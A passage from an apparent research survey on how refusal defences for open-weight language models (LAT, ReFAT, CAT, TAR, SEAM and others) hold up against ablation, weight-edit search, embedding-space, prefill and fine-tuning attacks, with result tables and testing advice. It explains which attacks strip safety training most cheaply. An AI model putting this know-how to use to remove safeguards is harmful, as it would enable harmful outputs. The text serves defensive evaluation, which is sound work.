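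An attacker who measures again finds a new direction because removals in earlier layers change the input to later ones. In the example above, the attacker measured a difference of (4, 3) on the unedited model. Suppose that after the earlier layers are edited, the difference at this layer is (3, 1). Removing the old direction, (0.8, 0.6), subtracts (2.4, 1.8) and leaves (0.6, −0.8), which the attacker can now remove too.

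The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the MT-Bench score after each round.

| Round | Undefended ASR | Undefended MT-Bench | ReFAT ASR | ReFAT MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 7.89 | 0% | 7.37 |
| 1 | 73% | 7.47 | 3% | 2.46 |
| 2 | 64% | 7.23 | 1% | 2.72 |
| 3 | 47% | 6.79 | 1% | 3.17 |
| 4 | 34% | 6.40 | 3% | 3.66 |
| 5 | 63% | 6.21 | 5% | 4.40 |
| 6 | 69% | 3.91 | 9% | 3.62 |
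| 7 | 69% | 6.16 | 60% | 3.46 |
| 8 | 59% | 6.02 | 46% | 4.01 |

ReFAT's rate stays at 9% or below for six rounds, then jumps to 60% in the seventh. A tester who stopped after six rounds, or after seeing the second round do no better than the first, would have reported a very robust model. The undefended model's rate also falls and rises again, so the last round isn't necessarily the worst case. The attacker can stop at any round, so the highest rate is the one to report. The limit of eight rounds is arbitrary, and ReFAT's rate might have gone higher with more.

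By the time the attacker reaches 60%, the ReFAT model's MT-Bench score has fallen to 3.46, less than half its score before the attack. The undefended model scores 6.16 after the same number of rounds, so most of the damage comes from how ReFAT responds to ablation and not from the number of directions removed.

It is less clear how much this damage protects anyone, because neither MT-Bench nor Llama Guard 2 measures whether the harmful replies are accurate or usable. MT-Bench scores answers to ordinary questions, and Llama Guard 2, the only judge in this test, classifies replies as safe or unsafe. A better test would score the quality of the harmful replies, or compare the attacked model's accuracy on difficult harmless questions in the same fields.

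ReFAT's MT-Bench score is lowest after the first round and then rises for four rounds, even though the attacker keeps removing more directions. If the removals only destroyed information, the score should fall. The shortcut suggested earlier, in which the model treats a zeroed refusal component as a sign of harm, could explain the rise if later rounds partly undo its effect.

The experiment tested two other trained defences but not LAT. Both failed while keeping much more of the model's quality. RepBend, which reshapes how the model represents harmful requests, reached a worst-case ASR of 58% in round seven, with an MT-Bench score of 6.62. Circuit Breakers, another name for Representation Rerouting, reached 75% in round three, with a score of 7.11.

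### What ReFAT does not rehearse

ReFAT recomputes its refusal direction every four updates, so it trains against an attacker who re-measures the direction on the current model. This training covers the first round of the attack above but omits several other things an attacker can do.

ReFAT always measures the refusal direction on the unedited model. It never removes that direction, measures a second one in the edited model, and trains the model to refuse with both removed. Withstanding the attack in rounds two to six therefore goes beyond what its training covers, though the model was already badly damaged by then.

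ReFAT's published settings also leave the first quarter of the layers unperturbed, but an attacker can edit those too. Each training step removes a fixed amount of the direction at each perturbed layer, so the model isn't trained against an attacker who removes part of it at some layers, all of it at others, and none elsewhere. ReFAT also never perturbs harmless requests, so it doesn't train the model to answer ordinary questions while the direction is missing. This could explain why the model's quality collapses under ablation. Adding perturbed harmless requests to training could fix that, but it might also make the attacked model more useful to the attacker.

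LAT's gaps, its norm limit and the small number of layers it perturbs, are the same against repeated ablation as against a single one.

### Automated search over weight edits

A search program treats the attack as an optimisation problem. It makes an edited copy of the weights, checks how often the copy refuses and how far its answers to harmless prompts have drifted, and uses the results to choose the direction, layers and removal strength for the next edit. *Decoy Direction Optimization* and Brugere and colleagues both used Heretic, a public tool of this kind.

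*Decoy Direction Optimization* reports the attack success rate of the most harmful of 200 edits to each model: 88.7% for undefended Llama-3-8B, 85.3% for ReFAT and 82.3% for LAT. Repeating the whole search changed results by about 3 points, so ReFAT's advantage over no defence could be due to chance, and LAT's is small.

The search also seems to damage the model less than repeated ablation does. *Decoy Direction Optimization* did not measure MT-Bench after the search, but it flagged edits that greatly changed the model's output on harmless prompts. It flagged the best edits to two other defended models, but not those to the undefended, LAT or ReFAT models. This check compares each model with its own state before the attack, so it does not show that the edited LAT model was useful, because the LAT model already refused most XSTest requests before the attack.

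A search might succeed where ordinary ablation fails because it can vary how much of the direction it removes. If ReFAT models use a component of exactly zero as a cue to refuse, an edit that leaves the component at some other value would avoid that cue. A search can also skip layers where an edit would reduce fluency more than refusal. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but a developer could check both by examining which edits the search selects.

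The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues gives a somewhat better result for LAT. The table shows mean harm scores over eight base models.

| Attack | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.455 | 0.436 | 0.643 |
| Several directions | 0.418 | 0.139 | 0.518 |
| Automated search | 0.820 | 0.506 | 0.704 |

Search was the strongest of the benchmark's five attacks on all eight undefended models. It was also the strongest on five of the eight models defended with LAT and five of the eight defended with ReFAT. The harm classifier gives low scores to gibberish and evasive replies, so scores this high mean that many of the edited models' replies were intelligible and harmful.

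LAT's mean of 0.506 makes it look more protective than it is. After LAT training, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.003 for harm under the search, but it also refused about 87% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test. Without that model, LAT's mean over the other seven rises to 0.578, while the undefended mean stays at about 0.82. LAT still provides some protection on average, but not on every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.862 under search, slightly above the undefended model's 0.847.

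ReFAT scores better than the undefended models only in the last row. Its poor results elsewhere may come from the untuned retraining discussed earlier.

LAT scores higher than ReFAT when results are averaged over attacks, but slightly lower when only the strongest attack on each model counts. Brugere and colleagues' composite score, which uses the average, is 0.517 for LAT and 0.391 for ReFAT. Because an attacker needs only one attack that works, the score can instead be calculated from the strongest attack on each model. It then falls to 0.215 for LAT, 0.230 for ReFAT and 0.170 for the undefended models. LAT loses 58% of its score because it resists some attacks almost completely and others hardly at all.

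### Measuring the attacker's cost

A persistent attacker can defeat both methods, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the attacker measured a direction, how many edits they tried, how long the attack ran, and how much it damaged the finished model.

Re-estimating or searching for directions takes little time. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that measuring the direction once takes about 30 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Eight rounds of re-estimation took 15 to 20 minutes, including the checks between rounds, and a search of 200 edits took 30 to 60 minutes. Brugere and colleagues found that search took 4 to 21 times as long as one ablation. Their ablation already tries many layers and keeps the best, so the ratio would be larger if the ablation didn't search over layers.

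Based on these times, LAT and ReFAT appear to lengthen the attack from about a minute to up to an hour, which is a small delay for someone who intends to publish the edited model.

Damage to the model can be a more lasting cost, because it affects every later user of the edited copy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* combines damage and success in one measure. The tester sets a minimum quality $\tau$ and reports the highest success rate among attacks that leave the model at or above it:

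$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\tau} = \max_{a\,:\,U(a)\,\ge\,\tau} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

Here $a$ is an attack and $U(a)$ is the quality of the model afterwards. Applying the formula to the eight rounds of re-estimation, with MT-Bench as the measure of quality, gives these results:

| Lowest acceptable MT-Bench score | Undefended | ReFAT | RepBend | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73% | 0% | 43% | 75% |
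| 5 | 73% | 0% | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 73% | 46% | 58% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% | 58% | 75% |

ReFAT is either the best defence in the table or slightly worse than RepBend, depending on how low a model score the attacker will accept. Its 0% means that every round of the attack left the model with a score below 5, so only the unedited model meets that threshold. A developer who uses this measure should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because the ranking depends on it.

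The measure's reliability also depends on which attacks it includes. Adding the automated search would probably remove most of ReFAT's advantage at the higher thresholds, since the search reached 85.3% without greatly changing the model's output on harmless prompts. The published results can't confirm this because they don't include an MT-Bench score for the edited model.

A defence can make an attack very difficult. The same search of 200 edits reached only 1.3% against RepBend on Llama-3-8B, and the result was not flagged for a large change in output. Repeated re-estimation still broke RepBend and took less time, so a tester who had run only the search would have greatly overestimated how hard it was to break.

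Testers should measure the effort needed to break the defence using the successful attack that takes the least effort. They should also report the number of estimates or edits, the running time and the quality of the resulting model. If no attack works, the result is only a lower bound on the effort needed, and testers should report how much effort they had used when they stopped.

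## Testing with embedding-space attacks and forced openings

Ablation and automated search edit the model. An attacker with the weights can also leave them unchanged and control the model's input instead. An embedding-space attack feeds the model vectors found by gradient descent, and a prefill attack writes the opening words of its reply. LAT almost eliminates harmful answers after a prefill attack, but in the one benchmark that tested both defences, harmful answers were usually more common with ReFAT than with no defence. There is much less evidence on embedding-space attacks.

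### What continuous vectors test

A token attack such as GCG must build its string from a fixed vocabulary, so it has to try many swaps to find one that helps. When it fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a string that works. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

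*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes an attack that avoids this problem. The attacker freezes the weights, appends extra vectors to those of the request, and adjusts them all at once to make a target reply $y$ more likely:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = \mathbf{e}_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla L(\mathbf{e}\,\Vert\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{adv}}^{t},\,y)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ holds the vectors of the request, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{adv}}^{t}$ holds the attack vectors after $t$ steps, and $\Vert$ joins the two. The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1, 0 or −1, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike the search in LAT and continuous adversarial training (CAT), this one has no projection step to keep the vectors within a limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) used the same kind of update and described continuous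 attacks as considerably more powerful than token attacks. It also raised the question of whether anyone can safeguard open models against them at all.

Every string of tokens is also a sequence of vectors, so a perfect embedding search with no limit would do at least as well as the best token attack. Real searches can get stuck, but they take little compute. Che and colleagues found that attacks on a model's activations or weights took fewer passes through the model than state-of-the-art prompt attacks.

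Embedding-space attacks may also help predict which models are vulnerable to ordinary prompts. Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge. The versions that were more vulnerable to embedding-space attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. For refusal, the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack, but they compared only nine models.

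### Attacks within the training limit

A bounded attack keeps its perturbation within a fixed distance of the original vectors. If that distance is the limit used in training, the attack tests whether the model resists the perturbations it was trained to resist. The attack should use more steps than training did, and several starting points. Brugere and colleagues list ten search steps for CAT and a default of 16 for the public LAT code. If the attack success rate (ASR) keeps rising as the tester adds steps, the model has learned to resist weak searches but remains vulnerable to other perturbations of the same size.

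The limit can be very small. For Mistral-7B, CAT let each token's vector move by 0.05 times the average embedding length. If two tokens have vectors of average length at right angles to each other, replacing one with the other moves the input by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times that length. This is about 28 times the limit, so CAT's training doesn't cover even that single change of word. An attack without a limit can leave the region that CAT trained on almost immediately.

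It is therefore surprising that CAT helps against prompts made of real words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers an explanation based on a simplified transformer with linear attention. The paper trains this model against embedding perturbations within a radius $\epsilon$, then tests it with an attack that alters the last few examples in its prompt. The result concerns transfer to input attacks and does not guarantee that the model will withstand vectors far outside the radius.

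A fair comparison of two defences needs the same absolute limit on the perturbation. The LAT settings listed by Brugere and colleagues allow a perturbation of Euclidean length 6 at the embeddings and at four hidden layers. If that limit applies to each token and token vectors have length 1, LAT's adversary can overwrite any word, while CAT's can barely change a word's vector. Testing each model only within its own training limit would therefore give LAT a far harder test. Plotting ASR against the limit for both defended models and the undefended one would avoid this.

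The number of vectors also matters. CAT perturbs the tokens already in the request, while the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* adds new ones. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that training against adversarial suffixes of one length protects against suffixes quadratically longer. Ignoring constants, training against 20-token suffixes would protect against suffixes of about 400 tokens. That result concerns suffixes, so a tester shouldn't assume it holds for a model that never trained with added vectors.

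### Attacks without a limit

An attack with no limit on its vectors can put a lot of information into the model. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. The model can't use all that capacity, but a few vectors might still carry a short answer.

Some successful embedding-space attacks are almost meaningless, because if the attacker optimises the vectors for one complete harmful answer, the model may only be repeating text the attacker already had. Che and colleagues call this answer-forcing, as opposed to eliciting information stored in the model. To avoid it, they optimised every attack to work for any prompt. Vectors fitted to one set of requests can't contain the answers to different ones, so harmful answers to new requests must come from the model.

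Another safeguard is to use only an agreeable opening as the target and judge the text that follows. The 2023 paper optimised for an affirmative response in this way. This test is easier to run because it needs no vectors that work for every request, but the judge must score only what the model adds after the opening.

An unlimited attack that elicits real knowledge is a threat to an open-weight model, because the attacker doesn't have to stay within $\epsilon$. But such attacks succeed so often that the final ASR is near 100% and can't be used to rank defences. It is more useful to compare the perturbation size and number of steps at which harmful answers first appear. If the attack fails completely, the tester should first suspect that the search is at fault.

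The number of steps limits how far even an attack described as unlimited can move a vector. Each signed step changes each of the vector's 4,096 numbers by at most $\alpha$, which moves the vector by at most $64\alpha$, so $T$ steps move it by at most $64\alpha T$. A report that gives neither $\alpha$ nor $T$ therefore leaves out how far the attack could reach.

### Embedding-space results for the three defences

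CAT has the clearest result. Its training helped against an attack that stayed within the limit, but an attack with no limit broke every CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested.

The evidence on LAT is less direct. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, including two that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. One of those two may be a baseline trained without an adversary, because its name contains "rt", which Sheshadri and colleagues use as an abbreviation for refusal training. Five of the attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or hidden activations, pruning its weights, or fine-tuning it. Che and colleagues report that every safety-tuning method was vulnerable to tampering.

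That conclusion covers all six tampering attacks together, so it doesn't show that the embedding perturbation alone broke the LAT model. The setup may also have favoured LAT slightly, because the perturbations were optimised on held-out examples from Sheshadri and colleagues' dataset and the LAT model had been trained on similar harmful answers. An attacker using different examples might do better.

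There seems to be no published embedding-space test of ReFAT. Yu and colleagues tested it with four kinds of jailbreak prompt and with ablation, and Brugere and colleagues ran no embedding-space attack on any defence. GCG succeeded on 13.3% of requests against the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. This suggests a minimum success rate for an embedding-space attack, since an ideal search over unlimited vectors could reproduce every one of those GCG prompts. The real rate is probably much higher, because the search can also change whatever other evidence the model uses to refuse once the refusal direction is removed.

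### Forced openings

Prefilling the reply with an agreeable opening takes little compute, while an embedding-space attack often needs many gradient steps to produce one, so it makes sense to run the prefill test first. If the model then answers the request, its refusal depended mostly on the first few words of its reply, and an embedding-space attack aimed at those words would probably work too.

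The attack's strength varies a great deal, so testing with a single weak opening can make a model look safer than it is. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used one fixed opening on undefended Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the attack success rate from 13% to 20% on BeaverTails, from 5% to 10% on AdvBench and from 7% to 11% on HarmBench. On BeaverTails, the rate rose more for smaller Llama models, from 15% to 30% with 1 billion parameters and from 16% to 37% with 3 billion. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured a much higher rate of 48.8% on undefended Llama-3-8B, but with a different grader and different requests.

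Brugere and colleagues tested several openings on eight models. The table gives mean harm scores, averaged over three training runs for each defence.

| Model | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.448 | 0.002 | 0.486 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.289 | 0.001 | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.149 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.773 | 0.008 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.528 |
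| OLMo-2-13B | 0.442 | 0.001 | 0.682 |
| Phi-4 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.475 | 0.003 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.339 | 0.003 | 0.503 |

LAT's score never exceeds 0.008. On Llama-3.2-1B, it also refuses most harmless requests, so a low score there means little. The Mistral-7B result is much better evidence, because LAT reduces the highest undefended score in the table to 0.008 while refusing barely more harmless requests. ReFAT scores lower than the undefended model only on Mistral-7B. On Phi-4, its score is more than five times the undefended model's.

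LAT's result is also stronger than the one Sheshadri and colleagues reported for their own Llama-3-8B, where prefill still succeeded on 6.8% of requests. The two figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

### Why LAT and ReFAT might differ

Brugere and colleagues don't test the cause, so what follows is inference from the two training procedures.

ReFAT trains on harmful requests followed by refusals. The loss on a refusal $y$ is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the request $x$ and the correct tokens before it:

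$$-\log P(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training on a refusal such as "I cannot help with that" mostly teaches the model how to open its reply, whether or not the refusal direction is present. To predict the first words, the model must recognise that the request is harmful, but after "I cannot" it can predict the rest largely from the reply itself. The model is never trained to return to a refusal after an agreeable start, as it would have to after a prefill.

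This would explain why ReFAT fails to help, but not why it does harm. Every harmful request in the training data comes with a refusal, and agreeable openings appear only after harmless requests, so the model may learn to treat an agreeable opening as a sign that the request was harmless. Models that already recover well from forced openings without the defence, such as Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, would then get worse by the largest amount, and their scores do rise the most.

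Unlike ReFAT, LAT has an "away" term that makes harmful answers less likely. If the code applies this term token by token, it trains the model not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun, which is very close to training against prefill. The targeted adversary makes this harder by pushing the model's activations towards the harmful answer at the same time. The settings that Brugere and colleagues list also appear to perturb positions in the reply, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues describe perturbing only the prompt.

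The earlier experiments on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this account. Refusal training with an away term but no adversary stopped most of the prefill attacks that had worked, and a targeted adversary protected much better than an untargeted one. But no experiment has tested the account directly by removing the away term from LAT or adding it to ReFAT.

The away term also doesn't specify what the model should write after a forced opening. A reply that breaks off or turns into nonsense scores as low for harm as a clear refusal. Brugere and colleagues report coherence scores, but their published prefill column gives only harm, so it doesn't distinguish these replies from refusals. A tester should read some of the prefilled replies and score their coherence separately.

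ReFAT's poor scores may also be due more to the version tested than to the method. Yu and colleagues released no code, so Brugere and colleagues reimplemented ReFAT and trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca instead of the original data. Under ablation, Yu and colleagues' own model could often recover from an agreeable opening it had written, so it might also do better against prefill, but they didn't test this.

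### Adding refusals after forced openings

The obvious repair is to train on the missing case. Brugere and colleagues added a term to ReFAT's loss that rewards a refusal $y$ after an agreeable opening $\pi$:

$$L_{\text{prefill}} = -\log P(y \mid x,\,\pi)$$

At every step, they drew $\pi$ at random for each request from a pool of 86 openings, so that the model couldn't memorise one phrase. The test used openings outside this pool. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the term lowered ReFAT's mean harm score under prefill from 0.532 to 0.199.

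This removes more than three-fifths of the harm and supports the idea that a lack of training on forced openings is part of the problem. But the repaired version is still about twice as harmful after a forced opening as the undefended model, which scores 0.101. The extra term may only partly undo whatever the rest of the training damaged. Training on forced openings doesn't guarantee success in other defences either. Abliteration-resistant tuning, proposed by Kuo and colleagues, trains on harmful openings but scored 0.302 on the same model.

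Improvement is hard to show on Qwen2.5-7B because the undefended model already resists prefill attacks well. Repeating the test on Mistral-7B, where the undefended model scores 0.773, would show whether the term can bring ReFAT's score well below that of the undefended model. The published comparison covers only prefill attacks, so further work could also test whether the term changes ReFAT's resistance to ablation.

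### Combining prefill with ablation

An attacker can also edit the weights and then force the opening. On an undefended 3-billion-parameter Llama, Kuo and colleagues found that prefill alone succeeded on 37% of BeaverTails requests, ablation alone on 59%, and the two together on 89%. They counted ablation as successful on a request if any of several dozen edits worked, so their ablation figures overstate the success rate of a single edited model. Against TAR, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, combining the two attacks instead lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 62% to 43%.

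This test matters more for LAT than for any other defence here. LAT's mean harm score of 0.003 was measured on models with intact weights, and the same models score 0.436 after a single direction is ablated. Brugere and colleagues ran the two attacks only separately. If LAT's recovery from a forced opening depends on the refusal direction, ablation would also remove that protection.

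## Testing with harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of compliance. The few published tests suggest that LAT and ReFAT give little or no protection against it. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B for 100 steps and measured a mean harm score of 0.790 with LAT, 0.769 with ReFAT and 0.727 with no defence.

### Why robust activations do not imply robust weights

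LAT and ReFAT perturb a model's activations during training, but not its weights. LAT trains the model to refuse when it computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$, where $f$ is the part of the model below the perturbed layer, $g$ is the part above it, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Fine-tuning replaces the weights $\theta$ with new ones, $\theta'$, so the model computes $g_{\theta'}(f_{\theta'}(x))$.

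LAT covers part of this change. If the attacker altered only the lower part, the upper part would receive $f_{\theta'}(x)$, the old activation plus a perturbation $\delta = f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x)$. A model trained with LAT could withstand that perturbation if it fell within the norm limit. But fine-tuning also changes the upper part, which LAT relies on to restore the refusal.

Suppose a toy model computes a refusal score $s = 0.5a + b - 1$, where $a$ is the component along the refusal direction and $b$ is other evidence of harm, and refuses when the score is positive. A harmful request with $a=4$ and $b=3$ scores 4, and a harmless one with both at zero scores −1. Ablation sets $a$ to zero, which lowers the harmful request's score only to 2, so the model still refuses it.

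Suppose the attacker uses gradient descent to lower the score on the harmful request. The gradient for each feature's weight is the value of that feature, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the first weight by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. The score drops to 1.5 after one step and to −1 after two, at which point the model complies. The harmless request still scores −1.

The attacker didn't need to know what $a$ and $b$ were, because gradient descent automatically reduces the weight on whatever evidence the model uses, including any new evidence that ReFAT trained it to use. Ablation, in contrast, works only if the attacker finds the right direction.

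Weights without the defence must lie near the defended weights. If training added an update $\Delta$ to the original weights, subtracting $\Delta$ removes the defence completely. For ReFAT, $\Delta$ is a low-rank correction. An attacker without the original weights can't compute $\Delta$, but any other nearby weights that make the model comply with harmful requests will work as well. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly fine-tuning finds such weights.

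An attacker could skip fine-tuning the models in these tests and download the undefended originals, which are public. The tests are still useful because they represent the case where a developer publishes only the defended version.

### Results for LAT and ReFAT

Brugere and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the most damaging ablation attack on each version of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives mean harm scores over three runs.

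| Version | Fine-tuning, 100 steps | Most damaging ablation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |

The LAT model scored 0.004 under ablation, but it also refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test when ablated. Fine-tuning still got harmful answers from it, so refusing everything does not protect a model against fine-tuning. An attacker who could choose either attack would reach a score of 0.832 on the undefended model, 0.790 with LAT and 0.769 with ReFAT, so on this base model the defences do little more than change which attack works best.

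The test covers one small model and one training budget. After fine-tuning, the gaps between the defended and undefended scores are 0.063 and 0.042, too small to show that either defence makes fine-tuning easier. Brugere and colleagues found that all seven defences they tried scored within 0.07 of the undefended model. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not distinguish defences, but the defences might have differed after 5 or 20 steps and converged by step 100.

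A larger test gives a similar result for 8-billion-parameter models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including LAT and ReFAT versions of Llama-3-8B. They used weights released by the researchers who proposed each defence, so poor retraining can't explain the results. The LAT model is probably the one from Sheshadri and colleagues, although the paper cites the earlier work by Casper and colleagues.

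For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations. They kept the one with the highest harm score among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B reached 0.88. Hossain and colleagues report partial improvements for only two of the five defended versions, and neither was LAT or ReFAT.

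The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply when a harmful request comes with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 across the 21 models, only slightly more than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights, so a defender gains little from blocking just one method. Another attack worked in embedding space, which means ReFAT has been tested against at least one attack of that kind. That attack raised harm comparatively little on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

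Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken refusal. After such training, the undefended Llama-3-8B had an average harm score of 0.35. Someone who adapts an open model to an ordinary task may therefore remove some of its safeguards without meaning to.

Larger models don't seem any more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller trial by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the undefended Llama-3-70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. They did not test LAT or ReFAT on the 70B model.

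### How few steps are enough

Much shorter runs can also work. Che and colleagues fine-tuned each of their nine versions of Llama-3-8B seven times, for 2 to 16 steps on 16 to 64 examples. Two of the nine versions, the LAT model and a control trained to refuse without the latent adversary, came from Sheshadri and colleagues. The seven runs also differed in their data and in whether they updated all the weights or only a low-rank adapter. One of the seven used only ordinary conversations.

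Fine-tuning tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks. Every model was vulnerable to tampering, but that doesn't establish how many fine-tuning steps the LAT model could withstand. The most useful comparison would be between the LAT model and its control at each fine-tuning budget, because it would show whether training against the latent adversary delays the attack's success.

The harmful fine-tuning examples came from the same dataset as those for the embedding attack, so these tests may favour LAT in the same way.

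### Removed knowledge is a different test

The best evidence that LAT slows harmful fine-tuning comes from unlearning experiments, where the attacker tries to restore removed knowledge. Restoring refused behaviour should be easier, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge and the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained it for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. On average, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the unlearning didn't use LAT, and 59.9% when it did. Two examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

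Che and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B are less favourable to LAT. They used RMU, which trains a model to replace its activations on hazardous text with a random vector. They tested hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, on which the original model scored 70% and guessing scores 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best tampering attack | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
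| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% | 84% |

LAT lowered the share of knowledge that the attacker recovered in Sheshadri and colleagues' study but not in Che and colleagues' study. The two studies used different base models. Their attacks also differed, as Sheshadri and colleagues used one weak attack, whereas Che and colleagues report the most successful of six kinds of tampering, including several fine-tuning runs. LAT might slow down a weak attacker and make no difference to a stronger one, but neither study tests this directly.

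Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undoes current unlearning methods within 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the exact figure is doubtful. Whatever the right figure, just one step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

### Reading a cost curve

A single harm score after fine-tuning can make a defence look useless or excellent, depending on when the tester stops fine-tuning. Plotting harm against the attacker's effort avoids this problem. The following numbers are invented to show how such a plot works.

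| Steps | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

At 5 steps the defence looks nearly perfect, and at 100 it looks worthless. The more informative number is how many steps the attacker needs to reach a chosen level of harm $h$:

$$n_h = \min\{\,n : H(n)\ge h\,\}$$

Here $H(n)$ is the highest harm score that any attack with $n$ steps can reach without ruining the model. To reach $h=0.5$, the attacker needs 5 steps without the defence and 50 with it, a tenfold increase. But if each step takes two seconds, the defence delays the attacker by only 90 seconds. A tester should report both the ratio and the added time.

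$H(n)$ has to be the highest score over many settings because steps vary in how much they change the model. A larger learning rate moves the weights further, and a larger batch uses more data. If a tester reuses settings that worked on the undefended model, the defended model may look robust only because it needs different ones. The number of steps alone is also a poor measure of effort. Sheshadri and colleagues took 20 steps on 2 examples, while Che and colleagues used more data in fewer steps, taking 8 steps on 64 examples. Testers should therefore also plot the curve against examples and computing time.

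The compute used in an attack also includes the search for good settings. An attacker who tries 40 configurations of 100 steps each has run 4,000 steps, even if the successful run took only 100. Later attackers can reuse the settings, though, so only the first may need to do the search.

As with ablation, the attack counts only if the model remains useful. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful configuration regardless of utility, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

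A defence's measured effectiveness can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, against an attack limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

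Developers have often reported that their defences resist thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps for the best defences.

None of these studies includes a full curve across fine-tuning steps for a LAT or ReFAT model. The runs by Che and colleagues come closest for LAT, but they vary the data and which weights are trained along with the number of steps. It would take little computing time to repeat one attack on the LAT model, its control and the undefended original at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to several hundred steps.

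### Defences against fine-tuning can fail under ablation

Some defences do train against changed weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after those steps:

$$L_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{refusal}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

A second loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless text.

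SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the gradient of the harmful loss to point against the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful loss, the ordinary loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

When the gradients of the attacker's loss and the ordinary loss oppose each other, training the model to comply also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.8, an attacker's step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08.

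Neither method simulates ablation, which edits the weights without following a gradient. Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B and then ablated the resulting models. The table shows attack success rates before and after ablation.

| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
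| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

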